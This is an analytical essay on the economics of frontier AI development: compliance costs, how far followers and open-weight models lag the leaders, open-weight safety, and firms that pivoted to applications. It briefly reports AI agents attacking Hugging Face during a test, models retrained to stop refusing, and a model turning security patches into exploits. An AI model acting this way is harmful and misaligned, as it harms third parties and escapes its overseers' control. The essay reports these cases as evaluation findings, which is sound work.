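The cost question needs figures from developers of different sizes, in the same categories, with the spending that a law caused separated from what they would have spent anyway. An economist could then fit a simple relationship between safety cost and annual budget *B*, where *a* is a constant:

safety cost = a × B^β

If β is 1, compliance cost rises in proportion to budget and small companies have no disadvantage. If β is 0, the cost is the same whatever the budget. Suppose a developer with a $10 billion budget spends five times as much on compliance as one with a $200 million budget. Its budget is 50 times as large, so β is ln 5 / ln 50, or about 0.41, and the smaller company spends ten times as large a share of its budget on compliance.

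A heavy burden affects competition only if it changes what companies do, so researchers also need data on market entry. The small number of frontier developers today is weak evidence that safety laws keep companies out, because there were already very few before California's law took effect. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* attributes the incumbents' advantage to the supply chain, the economics of development and the industry's belief that bigger is better, all of which would remain without safety laws.

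Better evidence would come from how developers behave near the thresholds. If the rules are a serious deterrent, an unusual number of developers should stop training just below 10^26 FLOP, or delay sales that would take them past $500 million. New York's law, which starts on 1 January, gives researchers another chance to compare investment before and after. With so few companies, however, the statistics will be weak, so researchers will also have to ask investors which projects they turned down and why.

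The standards authority could provide the best evidence on capture by publishing every application, with its cost, duration and result. If developers outside the founding group fail more often than founders with similar test scores, Gomez will have a strong argument, and the rejected companies might have a legal claim under the reasoning in *Eliason*.

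## Whether smaller developers can keep up with the leaders

Even with no safety rules, a smaller developer would have to pay for chips, researchers and data, and the leaders now spend more on these than most companies could raise. Yet in December 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had far less money, was only about three months behind the leaders. Smaller developers have found ways to save computing power, but people disagree about whether the savings can make up for the difference in budgets, and for how long.

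### What keeping pace costs

Anthropic's share-sale filings give the clearest view of a leader's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had $17 billion of revenue and $17.5 billion of operating expenses (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Epoch AI's Josh You puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The quarterly figure was 58 percent of revenue (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). OpenAI's computing bill is growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026.

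Developers use computing power for experiments, for the final training run that produces a model, and for answering customers' requests. The final run is a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final run accounted for about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. They found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese developers, 12 percent at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and 23 percent at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on trying out ideas, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released.

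Both Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they had to publish accounts. Epoch AI used these accounts and press reports of Anthropic's projections to compare the companies' costs in 2025. The Anthropic figures are therefore less certain, and the figures don't all cover the same period.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
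|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | Included above | 86 | 48 |

At these rates, the two Chinese companies together would have spent about $620 million on computing in a year, one-eleventh of Anthropic's total. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much about every six days. The Chinese companies' budgets have probably grown too, so the current ratio is unknown.

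The smaller companies also depend more on investors. For every dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about $2, MiniMax $6 and Z.ai nearly $12. Anthropic has had little trouble raising money. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In November, Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would bring in another $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

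A rich company can also get computing power more cheaply. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It is replacing the short-term contracts with long commitments. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the schedule for the $895.4 billion it has promised to spend: $69.8 billion falls due by the end of next September, a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. A startup with two years of cash can't credibly promise to pay anyone in 2045, so it rents at the higher price. But it won't owe money for computing power it no longer needs if demand disappoints or somebody finds a much cheaper way to build models.

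Researchers are expensive too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

### What DeepSeek's famous figure left out

Many people first heard that a small company could match the leaders in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors and American technology shares fell sharply. Commentators widely repeated a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had calculated that figure in its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

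DeepSeek stated in its report that the $5.6 million covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as the final runs that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek's total for research computing would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because it relies on other companies' ratios. The total would still be small by American standards, so DeepSeek's work is no less impressive, but a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have repeated it.

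The omission also matters for companies trying to catch up, because if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower that already knows can skip much of that expense. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their money on final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, which fits their reasoning, but Z.ai's is about the same, and three companies are too few to show whether they are right.

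### Doing more with less

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, which discusses Moonshot's previous model, Nathan Lambert makes the case that smaller developers can keep up with the leaders. He says Moonshot competes directly with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources". He attributes its success to carrying out known methods well, rather than to moving quickly to a new kind of model, as DeepSeek had. If he is right, other competent companies could do what Moonshot did.

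Developers can save memory and compute by inventing better algorithms. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record of earlier text so that the model needs less memory. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and training strengthens the answers that beat the group's average. This method doesn't need a second large network to judge the answers. Moonshot changed how the layers of a network use the output of earlier layers, and reported matching a standard model with 20 percent less training compute.

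Sparse models save more compute by dividing parameters into many groups, called experts, and using only a few groups for each token. Inkling, released by the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion per token, according to *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. By the 6ND rule, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that used all 975 billion parameters for every token would take about 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 times as much. The real advantage is smaller, because the full model would probably perform better and the sparse model's chips still need enough memory to hold all the parameters.

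A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 answers from its own R1 model, roughly 4 billion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3, and 62.1 percent on hard science questions, compared with R1's 71.5. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models.

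Published methods help even when the details are missing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins, and within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program using only a rough description. The team's program scored 80 percent on one accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the computing power. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced their own within months.

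Finally, a follower can rent computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so plenty exists outside any one laboratory. Chinese companies can rent chips through cloud services even when American export controls stop them from buying the same chips. A developer can also reduce how much computing power it has to rent by publishing its model's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that giving away Kimi K3 could spread it well beyond Moonshot's infrastructure, because other companies can pay to run it.

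### Whether the savings cover a tenfold gap

Cheaper training narrows the gap between a smaller developer and a leader only if it helps the smaller developer more. If training costs halve for both, a leader with ten times the budget can still afford ten times as much training. *Keeping up with the GPTs* applies this test to new algorithms, copying and distillation, for companies with about a tenth of a leader's computing power.

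New algorithms are a weak way for smaller developers to keep up with the leaders. A shortage of chips can push researchers towards bold ideas, but they need chips to find out whether those ideas work in large models. Some inventions also save more computing power in bigger training runs, which helps the leaders more. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, and both had plenty of computing power.

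Copying works only slightly better, because leaders can also read followers' papers and hire their staff. A follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the leaders' results.

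Distillation can help smaller developers catch up, since only a company that is behind has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI thinks it could let a follower use several times less computing power. The evidence for this is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini, probably a distilled model, lost to the full GPT-5 in only about 56 percent of head-to-head votes, though it did much worse on some benchmarks.

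Distillation has limits. Very small students learn much less. The Qwen version with 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored only 33.8 percent on the science questions. A student can also do well on familiar benchmarks and poorly elsewhere. Strong reasoning usually requires reinforcement learning too, so the follower has to build practice tasks and pay for the training. The leader can also keep its best model private, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so followers have to learn from a weaker one.

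Epoch AI concluded in April that these methods probably can't make up for a tenfold difference. Six months later, Moonshot produced the best evidence against that view. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the research company Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

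Outsiders can't tell how much this undermines Epoch AI's conclusion without knowing Moonshot's computing budget. If Moonshot had a tenth of Anthropic's computing power, its methods worked far better than Epoch AI expected, but a third would fit the forecast. Moonshot could resolve this by publishing accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai, particularly if it separated the cost of experiments from that of final training.

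### Why efficiency also helps the leader

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper training doesn't necessarily let smaller developers catch up. Better chips and algorithms have an access effect, which lets more companies afford a given level of performance. They also have a performance effect, which lets every company get more from its existing budget, so the biggest spender reaches new abilities first.

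An example shows both effects. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion a year on training, a follower spends $1 billion, and efficiency triples each year, so that a dollar buys three times as much useful training as the year before. This rate is close to what Pilz and colleagues' sources imply. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every year and chips' computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the combined gain each year is 2 × 1.41, or about 2.8. Each company's *effective compute* is its spending multiplied by efficiency, in units of what $1 billion buys in year 0.

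| Year | Follower, steady $1 billion | Leader, steady $10 billion | Leader, spending four times as much each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 120 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 27 | 270 | 17,280 |

The follower passes the leader's starting point of 10 soon after year 2, which is the access effect. By then a leader with a steady budget has reached 90 and is still ten times ahead. If a dangerous ability appears at 30, that leader reaches it in year 1 and the follower just after year 3. In the last column, the leader's budget grows fourfold a year, the rate Josh You found for Anthropic's computing bill. That leader reaches the dangerous ability after about five months, and its lead over the follower grows from 10 times to 640 times in three years.

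Followers can escape this in two ways. First, some tasks have a ceiling. Once a program reads handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy, further improvement is worth very little, so the follower catches up. Second, the follower's efficiency could grow faster than the leader's, for example through distillation. But the leader may have private methods, and it can use more of the best AI systems to speed up its research. If AI assistance accounts for most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimated, the example is probably too favorable to the follower.

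### The argument that the gap will stop mattering

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT reached a more hopeful conclusion for small developers in their 2025 paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argued that returns to computing power diminish so strongly that even companies whose computing power grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage. They assumed that developers train models to predict the next token in text drawn from a fixed distribution, and that the remaining prediction error is a good guide to ability.

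The reasoning is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the avoidable part falls with effective compute *E* as follows:

avoidable error = 0.20 × E^(−0.15)

Increasing compute tenfold then removes about 29 percent of the remaining avoidable error. The next table applies the formula to the follower with a steady budget and the leader whose spending quadruples each year. The last column assumes the leader's spending grew at the same rate before year 0.

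| Year | Follower's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Difference | Time since the leader was at the follower's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.9 years |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.067 | 0.077 | 2.0 years |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.022 | 0.066 | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 6.5 years |

The error gap between the leader and the follower grows at first and then shrinks, because the leader runs out of error to remove, while the follower keeps falling further behind in time. So the MIT team and Pilz and colleagues can both be right. The error gap matters more to a customer who wants a good model at a low price, and the time gap to a government that wants to know who will first build something dangerous.

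The figures for later years are unrealistic because the leader would be spending more than $10 trillion a year by year 5. A leader that had to stop increasing its budget would lose its advantage in error sooner. If both budgets had stayed fixed from the start, the difference in error would have begun to shrink immediately.

The assumption about ability is weaker, because a small difference in prediction error can separate a model that completes a long task from one that fails halfway through. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models also showed that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering its prediction error. A fair test would compare leaders and followers over several years on difficult private tasks where neither has reached the maximum score. If the difference in success rates shrinks while the difference in budgets grows, the MIT argument holds in practice.

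### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by finding the first closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. Raschka does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over the years. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon's Ergo had 323. It had been 93 days since Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score and 177 days since Claude Fable 5 reached Ergo's.

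The measured lag depends on the date chosen. Kimi was 52 days behind on 23 October, when customers could already use it through Moonshot's own service, and 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. The lag has grown by a day each day since, and it will drop when somebody releases a better open model. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's Llama 3.1 only 71, so the gap hasn't closed steadily over time.

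Forecasters have been too quick to see a trend in the gap between open-source models and the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap shrank from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 to between two and three and a half months for more recent models. About six months ago, the software company Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to similar data and predicted that the gap would reach zero on the date in its title. Raschka published on that date and found a gap of 93 days, although using a different index.

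Mozilla reports a similar trend in its September edition, which estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Doubleword's experience is a reason not to rely on that projection.

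Other measurements suggest a larger gap. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average gap of four months since January on Epoch AI's general index, up from three in an earlier study. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a gap of six to seven months in October. That estimate uses a separate index of hacking ability, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached by March or April.

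The measured gap also depends on the type of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models are four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The simplest explanation is that developers, deliberately or not, train on material close to the public tests. Lambert also bets in Interconnects that the Intelligence Index is somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier, because an average can hide a very different result on one test.

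All these figures leave out models that the leaders haven't released. Suppose a leader uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and a follower releases its own after two weeks. If the published gap between them is three months, the true gap is about five and a half. Embedded evaluators could largely settle how big the true gap is by recording when each internal model first reached a score that later became public. They could publish the average delay without revealing anything about the models themselves.

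Even the published lag gives a rough idea of how much distillation and the other compute-saving methods help. In the example with the fast-growing leader, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about eleven months behind. A lag of three to four months corresponds to having about half the leader's effective compute, and the six to seven months in cybersecurity to about a quarter. On these assumptions, the methods multiply the smaller company's effective compute by roughly three to five. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of "several" times, but longer private delays would reduce the figure.

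### Rich followers and new ones

A developer of open-weight models is not necessarily small. Ergo comes from Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, yet Moonshot's model is about three months ahead of it. Money alone is clearly not enough to keep up. Meta spent enormous sums but was behind for a long time, and came back into contention only this autumn.

Startups with good researchers but less money find it harder to keep up. Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. That was a huge sum for a young company, but it would have paid for less than three weeks of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. Thinking Machines, another startup, has at least released a large model. Raschka ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on the Progress Index, so neither startup yet leads even that group.

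An investor deciding whether to support another such company should give more weight to its second and third models than to its first, because a good first model can come from one clever idea or from heavy distillation. Staying within six months of the leaders through three of their releases would show that the company can keep finding savings as the leaders' budgets grow.

### What a closed follower needs

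A developer that trails by a few months might ask for lighter safety duties because a stronger model is already in use and hasn't caused a catastrophe. The argument is partly right. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to encounter dangerous abilities first, and want governments to require them to warn others so that everyone else has time to prepare. A follower then knows which dangers to look for and can reuse published tests, as long as nobody has trained on the answers.

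The leader's model was in use with safeguards, so a follower whose model matches the leader's from September needs filters, monitoring and security about as good as the leader's were in September, but not as good as they are now. Safety capacity should therefore depend on what a model can do, which means the follower's duties arrive a few months after the leader's. A follower with fewer customers can employ fewer reviewers, but it still has to run the capability tests.

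The delay does not protect a follower from accidents inside its own company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A follower six months behind could be running agents of similar ability in January 2027, and it could have the same accident if its test network is as poorly isolated as OpenAI's was. Its one advantage is that it can read METR's account of what went wrong before running those agents.

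### How much time defenders gain

Software developers can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model of similar ability should appear in March or April 2027. That leaves defenders a few months to prepare.

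Developers of open-weight models may be closing the gap with the leaders on cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

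A security fix also helps only after people install it. In another study in the *Open-weight models* collection, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could see from the fixes where the flaws were, and a lag of several months behind the best model made no difference.

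Researchers could measure whether the lag is long enough by taking a sample of serious flaws and recording how long it takes for 90 percent of affected machines to get the repair. If browsers take two weeks and hospital equipment takes two years, a six-month lag is long enough to protect browsers but not hospital equipment. A lag of a few months may help much less against biological weapons, since Pilz and colleagues expect attackers to have a large advantage in biotechnology even against defenders with better models.

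### Weights that nobody can withdraw

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't control that copy, just as a closed developer can't control a stolen one. Users can train the model to stop refusing requests, and some developers hardly try to make it refuse in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

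Most of an open-weight developer's safety work therefore has to come before release. Its tests should include versions of the model that it has retrained to comply with harmful requests, because attackers will do the same. When SecureBio found a gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, OpenAI repaired the model before release. It could also have done so afterwards, whereas Moonshot couldn't repair every copy of Kimi once the weights were released.

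| Safety task | Closed leader | Closed follower | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Has to look for unknown dangers | Can start from the leader's tests | The same, plus tests after hostile retraining |
| Monitoring | All use | All use, with fewer reviewers | Only its own service |
| Protecting the weights | Essential | Essential, unless an equally capable open model exists | Until release |
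| Correcting a mistake | Can change or withdraw the model | Can change or withdraw the model | Can publish a better version, but the old one remains |

A developer can get some of the benefit of a closed release by waiting to publish the weights. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing its weights. A developer that sold access for two or three months first, and monitored its service closely, would see how people misuse the model while it could still decide to keep the weights private. It would lose some of the publicity that comes with being close to the frontier, and the monitoring would not reveal abilities that appear only after retraining.

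Supporters of open weights have good arguments. In a 2024 essay cited by Epoch AI, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models protect users' privacy and become safer because many people can examine them. Defenders can also run them on confidential systems. If an equally capable open model already exists, publishing another adds little danger. By that reasoning, the heaviest duty falls on whoever publishes the first open-weight model at a new level of dangerous ability, currently usually a company like Moonshot or Z.ai. A small firm that publishes a model well below that level could reasonably do much less.

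Developers can easily abuse this reasoning, because any of them can say that a rival was about to publish anyway. Even if the rival was three months away, the early release gave attackers three extra months, and it gave them much more time if the rival was waiting for the same excuse.

Better evidence on real attacks would help to decide how strictly to limit open-weight releases. Investigators could record which models criminals and state hackers used, and whether a closed model's safeguards had blocked them first. If most serious attackers use stolen or disguised accounts on closed services, restricting open weights would achieve little for now. If they switch to open models after closed ones refuse, the months before open models catch up are valuable, and the case for holding back the first dangerous open release is strong. In biology, nobody should wait for attacks to provide the evidence.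 Researchers could instead run trials with novices that compare the new model, with its refusals removed, to the best open model already available.

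## Specialising in applications or tools instead

A company that can't keep pace with the leaders, or doesn't want to pay to, can stop trying to train the most capable general model and sell something else. Most AI companies never tried to train one, but those that tried and stopped are more useful to study because they knew what it involved and had to explain why they were stopping.

### The case for leaving

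Specialising costs far less than staying at the frontier. When Cohere changed course in December 2024, it had raised a little over $900 million in total. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing about every eight days. A specialist firm also pays for much of its computing only when customers use the product, so it needs less money before it knows whether anyone will buy.

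No single model is best at everything, so an application firm can send each task to the model that does it best, or to a cheaper one that is good enough. When a supplier releases a better model, the firm can switch to it and may improve its product without paying for the research.

Knowledge of a trade may be worth more than either advantage. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, observe that general models often do poorly in fields such as law and health care because the relevant data is confidential, while the organisations that hold the data can't afford to train a large model. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised examples, lets these organisations use their data without training a large model from scratch. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions.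 That dataset is tiny by pretraining standards, but a rival with far more computing power would still need lawyers to produce a similar one.

Finally, a specialist firm usually stays below the compute thresholds in California, New York and Europe, so it avoids the legal duties of a frontier developer. The public may also benefit, because when a company stops training frontier models, there is one fewer place where a thief could steal dangerous weights or an unfinished model could attack somebody during a test.

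### Four routes

| Route | Examples | What the firm adds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications on another company's model | CoCounsel; the rival legal assistant Harvey | Product design, private data, knowledge of a trade | The supplier's prices, terms and goodwill |
| Narrow models adapted from open weights | Cognition's coding model SWE-2.1 | Specialised training and tests | Somebody continuing to publish strong weights |
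| Tools and data for developers | Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data | Skilled people, software or computing power | A small number of large customers |
| Evaluation and auditing | Apollo Research, SecureBio | Specialists and a reputation for honesty | Access that developers can refuse |

An application firm gives up the most control. Suppliers of closed models normally keep a fine-tuned version on their own servers, so a customer that leaves can take its 30,000 questions but has to fine-tune and test a new model. A firm that adapts an open-weight model keeps the model it produces, and nobody can withdraw the original. However, it needs its own training staff and starts from a model some months behind the best.

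Companies often build both applications and their own models. Evaluation is harder to combine with other work, because doing other business with a developer threatens the evaluator's independence.

### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Germany's Aleph Alpha, which was expected to be Europe's rival to OpenAI, announced more than $500 million of new investment in November 2023 but had stopped competing to build frontier models by the following September. *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) describes the company's new main product, PhariaAI, as software that helps companies and governments use AI models from any maker. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," said its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, who also blamed the cost of computing.

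The company had other problems. Only €110 million of the investment was equity, while €300 million was a ten-year research grant and the rest was revenue guarantees. It forecast €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but made less than €1 million. People close to the company told Bergen that it made decisions slowly, and some former staff said it had concentrated on German customers despite pressure to expand abroad. A better-run company with the same money might have lasted longer at the frontier, though probably not until 2026.

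The new strategy let Aleph Alpha use other companies' models. When the state of Baden-Württemberg adopted Aleph Alpha's system for government employees, one part ran on the company's own model and another on a model from its French rival Mistral.

Cohere made a less drastic change three months later. It told investors that it would concentrate on models tailored to each business customer and improve its general models by training them better instead of making them larger. The Star's *AI startup Cohere to prioritize customized over larger models in enterprise push* quotes its co-founder Nick Frosst, who said customers wanted models "actually built for their specific use cases". He also argued that larger models don't always give better results, a view many people in the industry held at the time.

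The leading models have improved enormously since then, but Cohere's business didn't depend on progress stalling, because a bank that has to keep its data on its own computers can't use a better model that runs only on someone else's. According to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), Cohere's annual recurring revenue reached $240 million this year.

The two companies signed a final merger agreement on 16 September 2026, subject to regulators' approval. Cohere expects the combined company to have more than 1,000 employees, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, will invest €500 million and supply computing power through its cloud business. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, gives the deal's reported value as $20 billion, which is more than 80 times Cohere's recurring revenue.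 Investors are therefore betting heavily on future demand from customers who want an alternative to American suppliers.

### Krutrim

The Indian company Krutrim began with much wider ambitions, including building its own language models and chips. In late 2025 it paused chip design and moved money and staff into cloud services, which rent computing power and AI software to other businesses. Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026) reports that revenue then tripled to about 3 billion rupees (somewhat over $30 million) in the financial year to March 2026. Krutrim also made its first annual profit and said it had no immediate need for outside money.

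The change was harder on its staff and best-known product. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline* describes several rounds of layoffs in 2025 and the disappearance of Krutrim's assistant, Kruti, which ran on the company's own 12-billion-parameter model. Kruti had been part of the services of Ola, a ride-hailing company with the same founder as Krutrim. Krutrim's profit would be much better evidence of a sound business if it came from independent customers rather than mostly from Ola.

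### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, shows that a company can leave the frontier and still do serious harm. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, wanted to bring "personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth". Both left for Google in 2024. The next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company "gave up" on that aim. Futurism reports that the company began relying more on open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama.

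By then several families had sued Character.AI, accusing it of endangering children. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The following January, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides (Fortune, 2026).

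The change of strategy didn't cause these deaths. The best-known one, of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, happened in February 2024, before the founders left. But the danger remained after the change because it came from the product, a chatbot to which a lonely child could become intensely attached. A model much weaker than today's best could have that effect, and a law based on training compute would not have covered the chatbot.

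Character.AI is still looking for a business model. In *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, its chief executive presents it as an entertainment company that will work with studios and creators. Some users are unhappy with one of its newer chat models. 404 Media found a discussion of the model with about 1,000 comments, nearly all negative, including one from a user who called it terrible compared with the models the company had removed. Satisfied users rarely join such discussions, so this is weak evidence about users in general.

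### How Cursor became part of a frontier developer

Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI, was the most successful application firm of its generation. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) put its revenue at an annual rate of nearly $2.6 billion. Cursor built that business mostly on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which then began to sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

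Cursor responded by training its own models. It released the first, Composer, in late 2025. It used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning for version 1.5, and for Composer 2 it also continued the pretraining of an existing model. In April 2026 Cursor wrote that each increase in computing power had produced a more capable model, but that it had been "bottlenecked by compute". It announced a partnership with the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI and its huge Colossus data centre.

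The partnership gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX used it in June, two trading days after its stock market debut, and paid $60 billion in stock. Cursor (2026) announced the completed sale on 14 August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6, which it described as an early result of the companies' joint work. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* describes the purchase as vertical integration, with one company owning the chips, the models and the product that programmers use.

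OpenAI gave notice two weeks later, on 28 August, that it would stop supplying Cursor. It said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It proposed to end access on 12 November, after the longest notice period in the contract. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) treated the decision as a warning about relying on other companies' models.

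Cursor was well placed to cope with losing access to OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell estimated that they handled only about 5 percent of user traffic, according to Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Customers with their own OpenAI accounts could still connect them to Cursor. Anthropic kept Claude available on Cursor and gave it more computing power there. IDC (2026) suggests this decision may reflect the value of SpaceX's computing capacity.

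Cursor's founders and investors did extremely well. But even with billions in revenue and a good model of its own, the company decided it needed a frontier developer's computing power. This is evidence that a firm cannot stay independent for long if it specialises in a product where the leading laboratories also compete. The evidence is weaker for legal research or banking software, where the laboratories have so far competed less directly.

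### What a supplier can do to its customers

A supplier can stop selling to a firm because of who owns it or might buy it. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. The purchase later fell through.

Suppliers can also limit who may use their best models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview for good safety reasons. A small security software firm that was not among the organisations given access would have had to compete using a worse model. Rules that delay the release of new models would put every application firm in that position for a while.

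Price is a more ordinary risk. Suppose an application firm has $100 million in revenue, pays its supplier $50 million and spends $35 million on everything else. By spending an extra $10 million a year on staff and training, it could adapt an open-weight model to handle 60 percent of its work at a third of the supplier's price.

| Arrangement | Cost of models | Other costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
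| One supplier | $50 million | $35 million | $15 million |
| The same, after a 30% price rise | $65 million | $35 million | $0 |
| Own model for 60% of the work | $30 million | $45 million | $25 million |
| The same, after a 30% price rise on the rest | $36 million | $45 million | $19 million |

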